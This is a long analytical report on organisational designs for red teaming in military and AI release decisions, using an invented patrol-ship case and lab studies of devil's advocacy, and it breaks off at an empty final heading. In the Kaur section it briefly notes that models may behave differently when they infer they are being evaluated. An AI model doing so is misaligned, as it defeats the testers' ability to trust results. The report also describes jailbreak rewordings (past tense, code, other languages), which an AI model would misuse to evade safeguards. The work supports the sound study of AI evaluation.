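# Organisational designs for red teaming in military and AI deployment decisions

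## Two kinds of red team and the decisions they serve

A red team is a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, systems or assumptions. The name goes back to American simulations of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Armed forces now use red teams to criticise operational plans, to play the enemy in exercises and to break into their own computer networks. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use them to look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour in a model before customers get it. In all these settings, someone other than the red team makes a release decision, which is whether to launch the operation, field the weapon or publish the model, or to restrict, delay or drop it. Organisations connect the red team to that decision in different ways, and it is an open question which way changes more decisions.

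The Defense Science Board is a committee that advises the head of the US Department of Defense (DoD). Its task force report *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) defines red teams broadly, as teams that an enterprise establishes to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. The task force thought this deliberate challenge separates red teaming from other management tools, although the boundary is not sharp.

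The task force then named three types. Surrogate adversaries play the enemy or a competitor. Examples are the Army's opposing force at its National Training Center and teams that attack a computer network or invent counters to a weapon still in development. Devil's advocates criticise the organisation's assumptions, strategies and plans, and sometimes offer alternatives. The task force's example is a 1998 committee, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, that examined the same data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the ballistic missile threat. Sources of independent judgment are advisory boards and similar groups that the sponsor uses as a sounding board. Their members have often held senior posts elsewhere.

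Those types describe a team's role, but what the team attacks matters more to its effect on a release decision. A challenge team attacks the decision-makers' reasoning and produces an argument. A findings team attacks a system and produces a list of demonstrated weaknesses, often with ratings or scores. Devil's advocates are challenge teams, and surrogate adversaries are usually findings teams. Independent advisers count as challenge teams only when they argue against the course the organisation favours. Some teams do both kinds of work. The US Missile Defense Agency ran red teams that searched its missile defence system for weaknesses and, according to the Defense Science Board, were as interested in the designers' assumptions about the threat as in what the system could do.

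In AI, "red teaming" mostly means the findings design. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it in *AI Red-Teaming Design* as a way of evaluating AI systems to discover flaws and vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for a wider practice that also scrutinises governance structures and challenges the assumptions behind a system's design from its conception.

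### Playing the enemy and opposing the commander

In a war game the red side plays the enemy, and the players often call that side the red team. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, whose writer played in twelve war games over five years and led the enemy side in nine of them, uses the term this way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls a group that adopts an adversary's viewpoint a red cell, and notes that people often confuse red cells with red teams. It defines a red team as one that subjects an organisation's own plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to rigorous analysis and challenge.

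A red cell may fight hard and beat the blue commander badly, but both work for the same employer towards the same end, and the people who run the exercise decide how hard the red cell fights. In an instruction on the teams that attack its own networks, DoD (2024) tells those who play the enemy in exercises to work closely with the exercise's controllers and at a tempo that suits the trainees. Members of such a team don't have to believe that the commander's plan is a mistake, or tell her so. Network attackers who steal a password likewise take no position on whether the network should go live. When a red cell sinks half the fleet in a game, the result may well count against the plan, but somebody still has to make that argument to the person in charge.

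A challenge team starts from that argument. It tells a senior officer that her reasoning is weak, and it may never play the enemy. The Navy Warfare Development Command's *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook* (2011) expects some resistance at the top of the service, because a red team doing its job there will dispute admirals' assumptions and decisions.

Lieutenant Colonel Brendan Mulvaney, who directed the red team of the Marine Corps commandant, thought the confusion could put an end to challenge teams. In Armed Forces Journal's *Don’t box in the red team* (2012), he worried that new joint doctrine would describe red teaming as a tool for emulating and understanding foreign actors. He argued that officers who had taken a short course would never match real area experts at that task. Meanwhile, intelligence analysts and planners would learn the red teams' techniques, which are not secret,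 and absorb the teams. Groupthink would remain, and the commander would have lost the one group authorised to question her own organisation.

### One decision, two teams

In an invented case, a navy must decide by 1 June whether to install software on twelve patrol ships. The software sorts radar contacts into hostile and neutral. A programme office bought it, a planning staff wrote the paper that recommends it, and an admiral will sign the order. The office and the staff are the blue team, meaning they own what a red team challenges.

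The findings team gets two weeks aboard one ship. Its members send false identification signals from a fast boat, and in 34 of 200 runs the software labels the boat a fishing vessel. Their report describes the method, gives a 17 per cent success rate, rates the weakness as serious and recommends that the software compare each contact's claimed identity with its speed.

The challenge team reviews the planning paper without using the software. It notices that the navy intends to shrink the night watch because the software will do the sorting, yet according to the safety section, the watch will check every label. A smaller watch could not do that on a busy night. The team also asks why the order covers twelve ships when the argument for urgency concerns one strait, which only two of them patrol. It gives the admiral a three-page report.

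Neither piece of work can replace the other. Engineers could eliminate all 34 failures without solving the problem with the night watch. If the admiral restored the full watch, the boat would still pass for a fishing vessel until somebody looked out of the window.

The two products also have different weaknesses. The 17 per cent describes only the runs the team chose to make, and doesn't estimate what will happen at sea. CSET calls the choice behind those runs a threat model, meaning a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the circumstances in which they might arise. The threat model determines what counts as a fair test. A team told to try false signals will learn nothing about heavy rain. The challenge team's three pages cover more but prove less. The planners may have a good answer about the watch, and since no demonstration settles the argument, the admiral has to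 judge it on its merits.

### How the designs differ

The usual arrangements look like this, though individual teams depart from them.

| | Challenge team | Findings team |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The reasoning behind the decision | The system, as built or in use |
| Product | An argument, often with alternatives | Demonstrated weaknesses, often with a score |
| Reporting line | Directly to the decision-maker | To the system's owner or whoever asked for the test, then upwards |
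| Contact with the blue team | Reads the plan and questions the planners | Anything from open cooperation to concealment |
| Timing | Early, while several options remain | Once there is something to attack |
| Who may overrule it | The decision-maker, often without giving reasons | The official responsible for the system, sometimes only on the record |

Scores can mislead even where the threat model is sound. CSET found that most AI red-teaming reports prominently feature figures such as the attack success rate, the share of tests that a system fails. These figures make systems easy to compare but hide the variation between individual attacks. Of the 18 tools in CSET's survey that could run tests directly, over half used another AI system to judge the answers, and CSET found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgments were.

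Military guidance on reporting lines for challenge teams is fairly consistent. The Navy Warfare Development Command wants the team's leader to have a direct line to the commander. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* summarises a 2016 Joint Chiefs of Staff note that calls for a red team organisationally, physically and intellectually separate from the intelligence staff. When both study the same problem, their products should go through different approval chains.

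Under the DoD instruction, a findings team reports each vulnerability, how the team exploited it and how that affected the mission. The organisation that receives the report must then write a plan stating how and when it will correct the findings, and the wider military department or agency must document whether it has accepted, mitigated or remediated each one. These rules create a duty to respond: decision-makers must answer each point in writing, saying how they will fix it or why they won't. The handbooks rarely require such a response to a challenge team's report. The UK Ministry of Defence asks only that the sponsor, the official who commissions the team and sets its question, be prepared to accept its findings and act on them.

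Both kinds of red team can work more or less closely with the blue team. A team that works too closely with it may end up writing what its sponsor wants to read, and one that is too distant becomes what the Defense Science Board calls "just another sideline critic". For findings teams, the DoD instruction sets the degree of contact by task. Tests on a system that the department is still buying can be run openly with its owners, but on live networks only a few trusted agents know what the attackers are doing. A challenge team has little use for concealment, and it needs the planners' papers and some of their time. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that such a team may meet resentment and mistrust.

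The two designs differ more sharply in timing. Officers from the US Joint Forces Command told the Defense Science Board that red teams should start before people have invested large sums of money, and with them their egos and careers, in a concept. The board's task force agreed but added that heavy-handed red teaming at an early stage can kill a promising idea. A challenge team can start with a draft, but a findings team needs at least a prototype, and a full test requires something close to the finished product. The findings team's report therefore tends to arrive near the launch date, when delay costs most.

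Neither kind of red team can veto a decision. The Defense Science Board drafted a memorandum for the Secretary of Defense which states that red teams "are not an oversight function", and the Board says elsewhere that seriously considering their work does not imply accepting it. How often leaders reject that work is hard to establish. The Navy Warfare Development Command, drawing on the historian Williamson Murray, holds that policy makers have more often than not rejected or disregarded red team results at the strategic level.

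### A scale of effects

Comparing cases as different as a naval plan and a language model requires a common measure of what happened to the decision. The six-step scale below runs from the largest change to the smallest, with the admiral's options as examples.

1. Release stopped or withdrawn. The admiral cancels the order, or has crews remove the software after installation.
2. Release delayed. The date moves from 1 June to 1 September.
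3. Release narrowed or made conditional. Two ships get the software instead of twelve, or all twelve get it provided that they keep the full night watch.
4. Weakness repaired first. Engineers add the speed check and the order goes ahead on time for all twelve ships. For an operation, the equivalent is a planning staff that rewrites the faulty part of the plan before launch.
5. Objection answered on the record. The admiral writes down why she is going ahead regardless. Where she signs for a known weakness, this is a risk acceptance.
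6. Nothing changed.

When a case fits two steps, the higher one counts, so a three-month delay for repairs is classed as a delay. The scale measures how large a change was, not whether it was wise, so an admiral's decision to cancel a sound programme because of a bad argument also belongs on the first step. The scale also records what happened after the red team's work, which the work may not have caused.

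### Why the effects are hard to see

Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones, partly because confidentiality is part of the job. The Defense Science Board lists leaks among the typical causes of failure, since decision-makers lose confidence in a team that talks to outsiders. The Navy Warfare Development Command models the red team on the trusted adviser who spoke to the commander privately and not for attribution. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes a team for an Arctic Command in which one branch serves only the planning staff and may not write about possible flaws in a plan. Such a branch could save an operation without leaving a written record. Findings teams produce more documents, but outsiders see little of what they write. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) notes that the Pentagon's inspector general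 released a partly redacted version of a 2020 audit, which found that no organisation was responsible for making sure that units acted on cyber red teams' findings.

Public evidence about red teaming is skewed towards failures, because inquiries collect ignored warnings after a disaster but nobody appoints an inquiry into a plan that quietly improved. The UK Ministry of Defence opens its own handbook with the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq War and argues that red teaming could have produced a more robust analysis. That may be right, but the example was chosen with hindsight. Publicity from the organisations themselves does not correct the skew. Modern Civil Service's *Skills: wargaming and red teaming* (2023), a post on a British government blog, reports that SONAC, a challenge team in the Ministry of Defence, had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years. That figure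 does not show how many decisions the exercises changed.

Even complete records would not show what the decision-makers would have done without the red team. Suppose the admiral sends the software to two ships instead of twelve after the challenge team questions the number. She may already have had doubts of her own, or the budget office may have been pressing for a smaller order. According to the Defense Science Board, the Air Force's red team counted it as a success when its data altered a development plan or an acquisition programme. This is a sensible measure, but it credits the team with changes that a programme manager might have made anyway. A team's effect can also be underestimated, because planners who know that it will read their paper may write a better one. The team then finds little to object to and appears to have changed nothing.

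This missing counterfactual is a bigger problem for challenge teams. If engineers read in a findings team's report on Tuesday that the software mistakes the boat for a fishing vessel, and the fault is gone by Friday, there are few explanations for the fix other than the report. A challenge team's argument about the night watch is one of many things the admiral hears, so its effect is harder to isolate. The Defense Science Board similarly contrasted teams that work on a single project, whose success can be seen in lower cost, less time or better quality, with teams that question a whole enterprise, whose success may stay unknown for years. Counting visible effects will therefore favour findings teams whether or not they shape decisions better. The most informative cases have a record, made before the red team's report, of what the decision-makers intended: a signed order, an announced launch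 date, or a threshold, meaning a test result for which the organisation had stated a consequence in advance.

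## How a red team's work could change a decision

A red team most directly affects what the decision-maker believes about the risk. A test result or an argument may raise her estimate of the danger enough that waiting seems better than going ahead. That depends on how much she trusts the red team's work and whether that work could reveal the kind of danger involved.

### An invented release decision

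The patrol ships can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. Before any red team reports, the admiral believes the software has a serious flaw with probability p = 0.10. Releasing flawed software would lose the navy L = 100 (perhaps in millions of dollars), and a delay long enough for engineers to find and remove the flaw would cost C = 20. She releases the software if the expected loss, p times L, is below C. The expected loss is now 10, so she releases, and she would wait only if p rose above 0.20.

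A findings team now runs a test that ends in either an alarm or a clean result. The test catches 80 per cent of serious flaws, but it also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of sound systems. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would have a flaw and 900 would be sound. The alarm would go off for 80 of the flawed systems and 90 of the sound ones. After an alarm, p is therefore 80 out of 170, or about 0.47. The expected loss is 47, so the admiral stops the release. After a clean result, p falls to about 0.02 and she goes ahead, as she would have done without the test.

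The test changes her decision only 17 per cent of the time, but it is still worth having because it cuts her expected loss from 10 to about 5.4. The remaining loss comes from delays after alarms and flaws that the test misses. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4.6 to run the test.

By this measure, an objection from a critic who always objects has no value. He would object to sound software as readily as to flawed software, so p stays at 0.10. Organisations do appoint people to object. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The admiral can learn from such a critic only if his reasons contain something she didn't know.

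An alarm may also fail to change the decision. Suppose the programme's managers call the test unrealistic, as some Pentagon officials have done with real ones, and the admiral comes to assume that it gives false alarms for 50 per cent of sound systems. An alarm then raises p to only about 0.15, and the release goes ahead. Any assumed false-alarm rate above about 36 per cent would have the same result, so the managers don't have to persuade her that the test is worthless. People may also have the information and not act on it. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou cites an inspector general's finding that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission knew of numerous potential red flags before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, yet took no action to limit the risks.

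Now suppose the test finds no problems, but the challenge team then shows the admiral a kind of failure that the test didn't cover, the overstretched night watch. She puts the probability of a serious accident from this cause at 0.25, with the same loss of 100. The expected loss is 25, so she stops the release despite the test result.

Scores therefore change beliefs about failures within a test's coverage, the share of possible failures it can detect, and a challenge can add to the list of failures considered. The challenge's weak point is that nobody measured the 0.25. If the planners persuade the admiral to lower it to 0.15, the software will be deployed.

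### What a clean result is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives a similar release rule for AI models, but counts a delay as a loss only if the model was in fact safe. With the admiral's figures, this lowers the cut-off for p from 0.20 to about 0.17 and changes none of her decisions.

Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security vendor, then finds that a clean result is much less reassuring when the harm is rare. AdvBench, a common public test set, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 100 prompts or half as often. If all 520 prompts come back clean, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are instead once in 1,000 and half that, the same result reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. A regulator who starts from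 even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of one in 100. For a rate of one in 10,000, the regulator would need 92,097, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the calculation treats each prompt as roughly independent of the others. Real test sets often contain many variants of the same prompt, so a clean result is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The figures are more useful for judging whether a test is large enough to support a claim than for estimating how dangerous a particular model is.

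Kaur also explains that the attack success rate is a poor guide because what matters is how much more often an attack works on an unsafe model than on an acceptable one. Suppose, with made-up rates, that one team's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Another team's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, and even five failures in a row reduce the odds by a smaller factor. A report that gives only the 90 per cent makes the two campaigns look equally informative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) goes further and examines when attack success rates measure a system's safety at all.

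To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a reference model they know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the attack worked on them. Even a good reference model can mislead testers if the model under test behaves differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it.

### Failures outside the test

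This arithmetic doesn't account for harms that the testers didn't think of. A clean result limits how much harm to expect from the kinds of prompt tested, and that limit applies to actual use only if the prompts there are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

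Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes searching a fixed list of harms, at which automated attackers beat people, from adding to the list. Comparisons of human and automated red teams tend to merge the two. Gaikwad's main precedent comes from cryptography, where researchers spent years testing the mathematics of their codes. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed frauds against cash machines and found that almost none involved breaking the mathematics. Thieves had exploited faulty installations and careless bank procedures, which the researchers' proofs, though sound, did little to prevent.

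Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, putting 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available language model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second model judged none of the 75 English answers unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages. No native speaker checked the judgments, so some of the 35 may be errors of translation or labelling, and Gaikwad claims only that the gap exists. The automated test took about two hours on a laptop, but somebody first had to suspect that testing only in English would miss unsafe answers.

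Developers can also learn of missing harms from incidents after release. Gaikwad accepts that this partly works, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they are likely to miss the same people the tests missed.

Gaikwad's proposed remedy is a more varied set of evaluators, not a challenge team. A findings team can widen its coverage by recruiting people who know other languages or trades, but in-house teams may struggle to do so. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm and lack diversity. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), repeating an exercise may not increase coverage if the organisation assembles the team in the same way. The same doubt applies to a challenge team drawn from the planners' colleagues. A challenge team adds a review of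 the plan itself, and extra testers aboard the ship would not have found the contradiction about the night watch.

### Why an opponent might look harder

A challenge team also has to find its evidence, and economists have studied whether disagreement makes an adviser look harder for it. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model a decision-maker who consults an adviser who can put effort into finding evidence. The adviser can withhold what he finds, but he can't fake it.

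An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder to find evidence, both because he wants to change her mind and because he knows that if he reports nothing, she will suspect him of hiding evidence that supports her view. The drawback is that he will sometimes hide such evidence. In the model, she does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely, because a slight disagreement gives him a real motive to persuade her and hardly any reason to hide evidence.

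*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares an adviser biased against the decision-maker's favoured choice with one biased towards it. The contrarian is better if advisers can get only coarse information, because he gathers more of it on average. He is also better if the decision-maker can verify his reports, because he has less incentive to hide evidence against her choice. If the adviser is fully informed, or can easily get detailed information, either type may be better, depending on how the possible states of the world are distributed.

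These models describe authentic dissent, in which the dissenter holds the opposing view. But an officer ordered to play devil's advocate may not care whether he persuades anybody. The models also give more weight to evidence that the listener can check. A recording of a mislabelled boat can be checked, but much of what a challenge team produces is judgement. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of economic models and cases, traces failures to communicate both hard and soft information to people whose interests diverge.

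Dissent can also make a decision harder to carry out. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) model a decision-maker who selects projects and an implementer who carries them out. When their preferences differ, the organisation uses more objective information and the decision-maker's choices are more credible, but the implementer is less motivated. If a challenge team persuades the admiral to adopt a plan her staff dislike, the staff who have to carry it out may be less motivated to make it work.

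### Five routes from the team to the decision

In the invented case, the admiral hears every result and acts on it at once. Real organisations need a way to get the red team's work to the decision-maker and give her a reason to deal with it. There are five common ways to do this, and an organisation can use several together.

The admiral sets a threshold by writing in April that an alarm in May will mean no release in June. Managers who discover in May that the test was unrealistic are too late to object. Kaur recommends that, before making a decision, developers record the harms they will test for, the rates they need to detect and the criteria for the decision. Thresholds suit findings teams because a threshold needs a number or a clear pass or fail. Thresholds fail when officials rewrite them after a bad result, or when the test is too small to show that a system has exceeded them. Leaders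 who think delay is dangerous may also be unwilling to admit that they accept a high risk, and may press their staff for an estimate just under the limit. A threshold also leaves out any worry that nobody turned into a test, such as the unease some testers felt about a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

A red team can send its findings to the engineers as a repair list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends tracking the issues, ranking them by risk, fixing them, and verifying that the fixes cause no new problems. It argues that red teaming is merely performative without these steps. This route is quick and needs no senior official, but that also limits it. The list covers what to fix before a release that is already assumed, so a finding that ought to stop the release may be treated as just another repair.

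A repair list can also lead engineers to tune a system to its tests. The navy's engineers could add a speed check that catches the findings team's fast boat, but an attacker who slowed to the speed of a trawler would still get past. Kaur describes the same problem in language models that refuse a request in one wording but comply when the user puts it in the past tense, in code or in another language. Tuning also makes test results less reliable. Suppose it cuts the share of serious flaws that the admiral's test catches from 80 to 20 per cent, and nobody tells her. She would take a clean result to mean a 2 per cent chance of a flaw when the true chance is 9 per cent. If the loss from a flaw were 300 instead of 100, she would release the software believing the expected loss was 7 when it was really 27. Kaur proposes that independent bodies withhold some test material from the developers.

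Challenge teams gain most when decision-makers have a duty to respond, because decision-makers can otherwise ignore an argument without giving a reason. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, designs such a duty for company boards that approve AI strategies. Management may correct factual errors in the red team's report but may not soften or delete findings, and its response goes to the board separately. The board then records its decision and the conditions under which it will reconsider. The duty does not require anyone to change the decision. Managers can meet it by answering the weakest objection at length and skipping the strongest, and the decision stays the same unless someone has authority to send the response back.

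Escalation means taking a matter to someone more senior than the people who own the plan. The US Navy's security programme for ballistic missile submarines began in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. It answered directly to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. The Defense Science Board counted this among the reasons the programme had lasted so long. Without such a route, good work may have little effect. In a missile defence programme called the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers used commercial parts to build devices that could defeat American defences, and several of the devices went through flight tests. The board could not tell whether this work had much effect on missile defence. Escalation fails if the senior official has the same stake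 in the launch date as everybody below, or if the team escalates so often that the official stops listening.

A red team with a veto would not need to persuade anyone, but its mistakes would directly affect the decision. In the invented case, 90 of every 170 alarms are false, and the admiral is right to stop a release after an alarm only because a delay does less harm than an accident. A red team with a veto is held responsible for accidents but not for delays, so it has reason to stop releases that she should allow. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser works hard to persuade the decision-maker and to avoid suspicion, and he loses both motives if he makes the decision himself. Disagreement is therefore useful only while the person he has to convince keeps the authority to decide.

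Publication brings in outsiders, such as customers, legislators and rival experts, who can make a finding harder to ignore. It suits challenge teams poorly because their work depends on confidentiality. For findings teams, the problem is that the organisation can leave out important details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even a precise figure can mislead. In an older disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five answers to each prompt. Users receive individual answers, and the published figures don't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

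### Independence and interaction

All five routes depend on the red team finding something worth reporting. To do that, the team must know the plan or system well, which means spending time with its owners, while remaining willing to embarrass them. The Defense Science Board attributes much of the difficulty of red teaming to managing this trade-off.

Some of the Missile Defense Agency's red teams had little contact with the system's designers and described the decoys and other devices that an enemy might use against it. Their work generally went into a set of threats for evaluating the system, which had little effect on the programme compared with the threats that intelligence agencies supplied for its design. Other teams tried to exploit the system's own weaknesses and needed a continuous, detailed exchange with the designers. The board's impression was that these exchanges were hard to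 start and sustain, despite good intentions. The agency's director eventually put a prominent third team between the two sides to keep them talking.

A red team can interact with the people it studies and still be independent of them. The submarine programme had access to the details of the boats it was studying, and it reported to someone outside the programme that ran them. What a team knows about its target is separate from who controls its budget, questions and final text. Under Janssen's rules for boards, which focus on that control, a red team is compromised if it reports to the owner of the strategy, if managers can narrow its questions after the work has begun or edit its findings, or if it stands to earn money from carrying out the strategy. The team must also be able to report as a finding that someone denied it access.

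Capture occurs when the sponsor or the wider organisation gains that control, which can happen without any order. The Defense Science Board describes an engineer on a red team who has to challenge the chief engineer, for whom he used to work and will work again. He may choose a different topic instead. A captured findings team picks attacks that the system can withstand, and a captured challenge team picks objections that the planners can answer, though both look busy from the outside. Janssen concedes that rules on independence reduce the risk of capture but don't eliminate it.

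### Policies without matching practice

An organisation may not follow a well-designed route in practice. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) applies two ideas from organisation theory to AI red teaming. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Ren and colleagues see a motive for this in AI red teaming, because results can damage a company's reputation and so give it a strong reason not to disclose them. Means–ends decoupling occurs when people carry out a policy but it fails to achieve its purpose. When the link between a practice and its purpose is hard to observe, organisations tend to add procedures and keep reforming them, which takes effort away from the work the procedures were meant to serve.

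Suppose the navy orders its planners to answer every red team objection in writing. If they don't follow the order, an auditor can find the failure by asking for the file. But if they answer every objection on time with "noted, no change required", the navy gains nothing, and an auditor who counts answers will still report full compliance. Findings teams can fail in the same way, since a company can run every test on its list each month without ever asking whether the list is any good.

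*Security practices in AI development* discusses a harsher view, that red teaming is "security theater" in which developers acknowledge a danger and announce that they are already dealing with it. A sincere developer's announcement and exercise would look much the same, so theory alone can't settle how common such displays are. Better evidence would be a release that somebody stopped, or at least a fix that held up when a new team attacked it.

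### Mixed designs

An organisation doesn't have to choose between a challenge team and a findings team. Janssen's template puts the products of both into one document. The red team lists the assumptions that must be true for the strategy to succeed, grades the evidence for each, and states what observation would prove it false. The six grades are documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted and unknown, and each tells the board how far it may rely on the assumption. For the invented navy, part of the list might look like this:

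| Assumption | Grade and reason | What the grade means for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The ships' computers can run the software | Documented: inspection records for all twelve | Defensible unless new evidence contradicts it |
| The software will recognise a hostile fast boat | Contradicted: it failed in 34 of 200 runs | Redesign, reject or accept the risk explicitly |
| The night watch will check every label | Contradicted: the same plan shrinks the watch | Redesign, reject or accept the risk explicitly |
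| All twelve ships need the software now | Asserted: the evidence concerns two ships | Not a basis for the decision |
| The supplier can repair faults at sea | Unknown: the supplier withheld its records | A finding in itself |

The item about the boat came from a test and the one about the night watch came from reading the plan, but the admiral can see both on one page and has to deal with both. The list also shows where a further test would help most. Janssen acknowledges that a reader may mistake the grades for probabilities. The admiral can't tell from a grade of "contradicted" whether p is 0.15 or 0.50, and her decision depends on which it is.

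Janssen proposes a design and does not claim to have validated it empirically. The report suggests several ways to validate it, including a controlled exercise in which boards review an AI strategy with and without the red team's documents. Janssen also wants to know whether independent reviewers would give the same assumption the same grade. If they would not, a manager could dispute a grade as easily as the admiral's managers disputed the test.

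Other mixtures start from the test. The last question in Kaur's template for reporting a clean result is whether the harm is so rare that no feasible number of prompts could rule it out. If so, the developer should say that clean results cannot certify the system against that harm, and name the other evidence it relies on. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends a regular exchange in which people who study the whole system and its setting tell the model's testers what to attack, and a weakness found in the model leads to a fresh look at the wider risks.

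The order of the argument could also be reversed. Usually the blue team writes the case for release and the red team criticises it, so the blue team chooses what the document is about. Instead, the red team could write the case against release and the blue team could answer it. The night watch would then be on the first page of the admiral's papers, and the planners would have to explain it before they got to the benefits.

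## Laboratory experiments on devil's advocates and dissenters

Che and Kartik's model concerns advisers who really disagree. Researchers have also studied people assigned to object, mostly in small groups of students or managers working on a business problem. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since 1969.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that in 1587 the Catholic Church began to examine everything negative about each candidate for sainthood, with a devil's advocate to argue against the candidate. The Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a real critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. It heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects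 that he improved the scrutiny anyway, but there is no comparison case without him. Researchers can make that comparison in a laboratory by giving the same problem to groups with and without a critic.

Laboratory experiments have mostly compared four procedures. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. Under devil's advocacy, somebody attacks the proposed plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, somebody opposes the plan with a full counter-plan built on contrary assumptions. Under the expert approach, the decision-makers get a specialist's recommendation that nobody attacks. In the invented patrol ship example, a devil's advocate would say that the night watch is too small, while a dialectical inquirer would present a plan in which sailors sort the radar contacts themselves.

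### Arguing compared with agreeing

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reported an experiment that compared consensus with two kinds of conflict, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Groups analysed a written business case, and judges rated their assumptions and plans. Fjermestad cites the experiment as evidence that both kinds of conflict can improve decisions. However, members of the conflict groups were less satisfied with the process.

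A follow-up study, *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), tested fast-advancing middle managers who were involved in strategic planning. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members also reported more rethinking of their own assumptions and recommendations, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. The researchers found no differences between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, so a full counter-plan had no measurable advantage over criticism alone.

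The managers used their methods more than once. With experience, they made better decisions, rethought more, reacted better to the process and finished sooner. A new red team's first exercise may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do later, and most experiments stop after one session.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation for the better results by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. If the same holds in a planning office, five planners who aim to agree may produce a paper about as good as one average planner would have written alone.

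"Significantly" here has its statistical meaning, that chance alone would seldom produce a difference as large as the one observed. The difference may still have been too small to matter to an organisation, and the judges' ratings are hard to convert into lives, money or months of delay.

In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of the written case, to try to do without judges. Sixteen groups of four undergraduates played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played in a single day. The researchers divided the groups equally among dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus and a control condition, then recorded how much each group spent on factories and on research and development. Dialectical inquiry groups spent significantly more on both than groups in any other condition, which the researchers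 took as a sign of better long-term planning.

Spending more is weak evidence of a better decision, because a company can build too many factories. The game could have shown which groups made money. Also, only two groups of managers used each method, so even if the methods made no difference, both dialectical groups would outspend both consensus groups one time in six. With four student groups per method, all four dialectical groups would outspend all four consensus groups by chance one time in 70.

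Chanin and Simko also contradicted the earlier finding on satisfaction. Their participants preferred both conflict methods to consensus and found the debates in dialectical inquiry exhilarating, so conflict doesn't always seem to make people uncomfortable. Perhaps people enjoy an argument more in a game than over a written case.

Chanin and Simko doubted that a company could find people willing to attack its plans by arguing the complete opposite. They suggested that two subgroups each write a plan, swap them, and argue for the other's, so that people would be less protective of their own work. They did not test this, but a planning staff could try it in an afternoon.

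The effect of an assigned critic also depends on the group's members. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task with no clear right answer. They grouped participants by whether they were high or low in cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several sides and connect them. Devil's advocacy groups stated better assumptions than dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to produce a plan. Devil's advocacy groups with low-complexity members made worse recommendations than all the other groups, and their members took part less equally. Criticism may have given those groups more to think about than they could turn into a plan.

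All these comparisons concern the value of structured argument. An organisation without a red team resembles the consensus groups, so the results give it some reason to set up a challenge team. They don't help it choose between a challenge team and a findings team.

### Criticism compared with an expert's report

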